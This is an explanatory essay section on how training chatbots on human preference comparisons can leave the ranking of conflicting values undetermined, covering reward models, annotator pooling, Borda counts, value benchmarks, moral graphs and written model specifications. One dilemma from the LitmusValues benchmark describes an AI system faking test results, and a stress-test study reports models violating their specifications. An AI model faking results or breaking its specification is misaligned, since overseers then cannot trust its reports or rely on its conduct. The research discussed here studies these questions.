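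## What are the consequences for AI systems trained on human judgements?

Companies that train chatbots also learn about people's values by showing them two responses to the same request and asking which is better. They then use the answers to shape what the chatbot does. Like the carer's choices, these answers reveal how people rank two values only when each response favours a different one.

### How preference training works

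The usual method of training AI systems on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) divides into three stages. First, annotators compare pairs of responses. Then a program called a reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring each response. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

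*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) explains that the standard reward model is the logistic choice model with $\alpha = 1$, applied to the scores of the two responses. The request is the context. Anything it adds equally to both scores cancels, so it matters only if it changes how much the features of a response count. The paper's example is brevity, which people want more of in a summary than in a story. A reward model takes the request and the response together as input, so it could learn a conditional ordering if the comparisons revealed one.

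But a conflict that is rare in the data has very little effect on training. Suppose a company collects 100,000 comparisons, only ten of which set someone's safety against their autonomy. The reward model's penalty for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice, so a 50 per cent guess has a penalty of 0.69. If the average penalty is 0.6, the total is 60,000. Learning to predict all ten conflicts perfectly instead of guessing would lower that total by about 7, or roughly 0.01 per cent.

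### When two values coincide in the training data

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when two values usually favour the same response. They used a public data set in which each response has separate scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated the preferences themselves, giving instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness, and varied the correlation between the two scores in training. Then they tested the reward models on new pairs of responses, including sets of pairs in which the scores were negatively correlated.

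| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on data like the training data would hardly notice the problem, because accuracy falls by less than two points in the middle column. It falls by nearly seven in the right-hand column, which covers pairs in which the values conflict. The correlation in the full data set is 0.63, so a developer using it would get results close to those in the third row. Some of the loss has another cause, since accuracy is lower on conflicting pairs even when the training correlation is zero, probably because their total scores are closer together.

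*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests a more extreme case, in which a value and a superficial feature always coincide. In its example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant that has seen only these choices can't tell whether the patient cares about the explanations or the specialty.

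They showed nine language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, between 5 and 40 choices of this kind and then separated the two features. Only 30 per cent of the time, the models predicted that the user would follow the value. Seeing 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, which makes sense because every example contained the same coincidence.

Neither prediction contradicts the examples, so a low score isn't strictly an error. But when Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to go by the underlying value, the figure rose only to 33 per cent. The models could recognise which option fitted a value when told the value, so they seem to have difficulty working it out from the choices. All nine models date from before mid-2025 and learned from examples in a prompt rather than from training, so newer or specially trained models may do better.

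### Where the missing ranking comes from

A reward model produces a ranking even when the comparisons don't determine one. As we saw earlier, gradient descent leaves an untested weight at its starting value. Reward models usually start as copies of a language model trained on large amounts of text, so their starting values aren't neutral.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by having reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preferences, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

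To check the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both starting points, using identical data and settings. The Llama versions favoured words about individual achievement and the Gemma versions favoured words about relationships. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then a gap remained for models built on Alibaba's Qwen.

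Scores for single words show that two developers could train two models on the same human judgements and get different values. If that can happen for values as common as love and freedom, it seems more likely for a conflict that appears ten times in 100,000 comparisons. The scores don't show which response a reward model would prefer when freedom and friendship conflict in a real request.

### Two people who look like one

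RLHF also assumes that when annotators disagree, pooling their answers recovers the right one. Suppose a company is training a chatbot to advise carers. One annotator, Vera, always ranks a patient's safety above autonomy, and the other, Alan, always does the reverse. There are 100 questions about medicines and 100 about outings, and for each one the annotator chooses between a safer answer and one that leaves more to the patient. Vera used to be a nurse, so she takes 90 of the medicine questions and 10 of the outing questions. Alan takes the rest.

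In the pooled record, the annotators chose the safer answer 90 per cent of the time for medicines and 10 per cent for outings. A reward model would learn to put safety first for medicines and autonomy first for outings. Neither annotator holds that conditional ordering, but we would expect the same percentages from two annotators who did hold it and made a mistake one time in ten.

| What the company collects | Vera and Alan | Two people who share the conditional ordering |
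|---|---|---|
| Pooled answers to the questions each person took | safer answer wins 90% for medicines, 10% for outings | the same |
| Pooled answers to questions assigned at random | 50% for both | 90% for medicines, 10% for outings |
| One person's answers to both kinds of question | the same value wins on both | the winning value changes |
| The same question put twice to one person | the answer never changes | the answer changes 18% of the time |

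Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general result behind the last row. Count the safer answer as +1 and the other as −1, and let $\tau$ be the variance between people in their average answer to a question. Then

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two randomly chosen annotators disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer. For medicines, two answers drawn from the pool differ 18 per cent of the time in both columns. With Vera and Alan, all of that is lasting disagreement between people ($\tau = 0.36$). In the other column, it is all error ($\tau = 0$).

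However, repeated questions don't show that either person's ordering is fixed. Two people who disagree about medicines might each rank the values the other way round for outings, so the company also needs each person's answers to both kinds of question.

An either/or choice can also hide indifference. If an answer wins half the time, people may be split into two opposed camps, they may all be choosing erratically, or they may all see no difference. Saravanan and colleagues show that the company can identify indifference by letting people decline to choose.

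Rankings of three responses can reveal differences that comparisons of two can't. Suppose half of a group ranks a cautious answer first, a compromise second and a bold answer last, and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if half ranked the compromise first, the cautious answer second and the bold one last, and the rest reversed that order. If each person judges only one pair, the results can't show whether the compromise is everybody's second choice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general proof that anonymous pairwise comparisons can't identify the types of annotator in a mixed group.

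### How pooling picks a winner

A widely used data set from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, resembles the case of Vera and Alan. Part of it contains ordinary requests for help, with judgements of which response is more helpful. The rest contains attempts to get harmful answers, with judgements of which response is less harmful. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on a version of this data with artificial labels added to test each standard on the other kind of request. They told the models which standard applied, but when each standard had appeared with only one kind of request in training, the models were right just under 55 per cent of the time on the other kind. Accuracy rose as the pairings of standards and requests in the training data became more mixed.

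Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when annotators disagree but compare every pair of responses equally often, a model that learns a single score for each response ranks the responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average share of judgements it wins against the alternatives.

This can reverse a majority preference. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators put avoiding harm first. They rank a cautious answer first, a bold answer second and two clumsier versions of the bold answer last. The other 40 per cent rank the bold answer first, its clumsy versions next and the cautious answer last. The cautious answer wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others, so its average is 60 per cent. The bold answer wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with the cautious answer and all of those with the clumsy versions,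 so its average is 80 per cent and it gets the higher score. Without the clumsy versions, the cautious answer would win. The value that seems to come first can therefore depend on which other responses the developer included. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), the same rule applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

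Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest predicting a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. On Anthropic's data, their method detected that something missing from the record was affecting the judgements, and it gave wide ranges where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A wide range would warn the company about Vera and Alan, but the company couldn't tell from it which of them the chatbot should follow.

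### Inferring a model's priorities from its choices

Researchers have begun to infer the priorities of trained language models from their choices, as we did with the carer. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LitmusValues, a test built from 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been faking test results, but exposing this would halt trials that are helping dying patients. A language model wrote the dilemmas and labelled the values behind each option. Each time a model chose an option, the values behind that option scored a win over the values behind the other, and the researchers turned these wins into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

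In a test of more than 20 models, the leading model from each developer ranked privacy first or second among 16 values, and put creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. These leading models differed on care, which Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 placed in their top three while GPT-4.1 placed it tenth. Giving a model more time to reason made little difference.

The models' stated values poorly predicted these choices. Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more. Privacy ranked fourteenth in both models' answers, although it ranked first in their choices. The correlation between the stated and inferred rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude.

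Elo ratings can overstate a value's priority, as the carer's lift example shows. If privacy often appears on the same side as truthfulness, its rating rises even when truthfulness alone would have decided the choice. A high rating may also reflect a large trade-off weight rather than a strict rank. The choices behind the ratings are also answers about imaginary situations, and such answers only modestly predicted what people did in the shock experiments.

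The ratings also changed depending on who was affected. Justice ranked about seven places higher, and privacy about six, when humans were affected than when other AI systems were. Chiu and colleagues suggest that it may be unclear what justice or privacy means for an AI system. If so, these values are less relevant when AI systems are affected, and the models' priorities may be the same in both contexts.

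### Do later tests find the same gap?

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) used 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit to write 15,000 questions with four possible actions, each expressing a different one of Schwartz's ten values. Ten models and 47 Americans answered these questions and a standard questionnaire about their values. The correlation between questionnaire answers and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, so the gap between stated values and choices isn't unique to models.

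The ten models chose almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair. Correlations between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of that spread is chance, because each person answered only about 107 questions. People who saw the same question twice gave the same answer 69 per cent of the time.

The average person's choices had a correlation of 0.99 with the average model's. People and models may share an order of values, or the actions written for some values may have been better advice. Language models wrote these actions. If the one labelled "benevolence" was usually sensible and the one labelled "power" was usually obnoxious, people and models with quite different priorities would make similar choices. The agreement can't show which explanation is right.

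*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro, on 1,440 questions built from 12 pairs of opposed values. All ten models gave more priority to benevolence and tradition in concrete conflicts than in an abstract questionnaire. Nine gave less to conformity and nine gave less to power. Under time pressure and high stakes, the models shifted away from pleasure and towards security and achieving goals.

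They also assigned the models roles, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist in a dispute over government surveillance. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the model expressed the value most strongly when its role favoured that value, less when it had no role, and least when its role opposed the value. This is weak evidence that the models' priorities changed, because a model that argues a case on request is following an instruction, much as a lawyer can argue for either side without changing their values. The shifts under pressure are better evidence, though raising the stakes may make security more relevant without changing its rank.

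Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, represent a model's priorities as a network of arrows, each pointing from a value the model prioritizes in a given context to one it ranks lower. The arrows can differ between contexts and can form cycles. If there is a cycle within one context, no strict ordering describes the model's priorities there, but an Elo table would still rank the values and so hide the cycle.

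### Asking which value is wiser

Neither pooled comparisons nor a model's own statements reliably reveal an ordering, so some researchers want to collect the ordering directly. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) do this one context at a time. A chatbot interviews people about how an AI system should answer a particular request, then writes a "values card" summarising what each person would pay attention to. One request came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. One card was about whether the answer encouraged her to make her own choice, and another was about whether it helped her find people with more life experience. Participants then judged which of two cards was wiser in that context. These judgements form a *moral graph*, which links each card to those that people consider wiser.

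In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive requests, 89 per cent of participants felt well represented. The same share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value didn't come out as the wisest. The values of people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these people as experts.

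The main difficulty is covering the contexts where values conflict. A moral graph built from questions about dressing and meals would contain no judgement about safety and autonomy in a smoke-filled corridor, so, like the ordinary mornings, it would leave the ranking of those two values open. Klingefjord and colleagues can reply that a chatbot can interview many people cheaply, so a developer could seek out contexts where values conflict. They also designed the cards to apply to new situations. But they left training a model on the graph to future work, so neither the trial nor participants' approval of the process can show that a model would apply the values correctly in those situations.

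### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that, in most cases, AI systems should not be trained to match human preferences. People construct their preferences from their reasons and values, the paper argues, so preferences change with time and context, and some values may have no common scale. It would keep learned reward functions for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off. For other tasks, it proposes that an AI system follow the norms appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in that role help negotiate those norms.

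Agreeing on norms would help with hidden priorities, because people can agree on a norm before any choice has tested it. A nursing home's fire procedure can require a care robot to get residents out, regardless of what the robot has learned from quiet mornings. Vera and Alan would only have to agree on what an adviser to carers should say, not on how to rank safety and autonomy in life.

However, norms conflict too. A care robot should protect residents and also respect their wishes, and someone has to decide which norm takes priority when it can't follow both. If the negotiators leave that open, the robot must infer the priority from how people behave, which is the original problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose having many AI systems with different standards, so that nobody needs a single ranking of values for all of humanity. This works best for a machine with a narrow job. For a general-purpose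 chatbot, they propose the ideal of a good assistant, but that role is so broad that most conflicts between values can arise within it.

### Writing the priorities down

AI companies can also state priorities in a published document, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. The Model Spec's chain of command places OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of developers and users, so it ranks instructions rather than values.

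A written rule can rank two values that never conflict in the training data. Some evidence suggests that explicit rankings help. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a reward model that takes a written principle as input before scoring responses. On hard cases where the correct response was less elaborate than the wrong one, the model did noticeably worse when the principle gave accuracy and length equal importance than when it gave one of them priority.

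But written principles often fail to settle the conflicts they are meant for. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports a test of twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios, each forcing a choice between values. The responses revealed conflicting principles, ambiguous wording, and guidance too coarse to separate good responses from poor ones. In scenarios where the models disagreed most, they violated the specifications 5 to 13 times as often. Klingefjord and colleagues similarly complain that several principles in a constitution may apply to a request without any indication of which comes first in that context.

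If the ranking were strict, the small-risks objection would apply again. A chatbot that put avoiding harm strictly first could answer almost no medical questions, so the document would need thresholds as well as ranks.

Defenders of written rules can reply that these faults can be fixed. The stress-test paper recommends using the scenarios where models disagree to find the passages that need clarifying. But clarifying the text doesn't ensure that a model follows it, and asking the model about its priorities isn't an adequate check, since GPT-4o ranked privacy fourteenth when asked but first in its choices. To find out whether a chatbot for carers really puts safety above autonomy, a developer would have to test it on cases like the fire, varying the details so that it can't get them right just by recognising the word "smoke".
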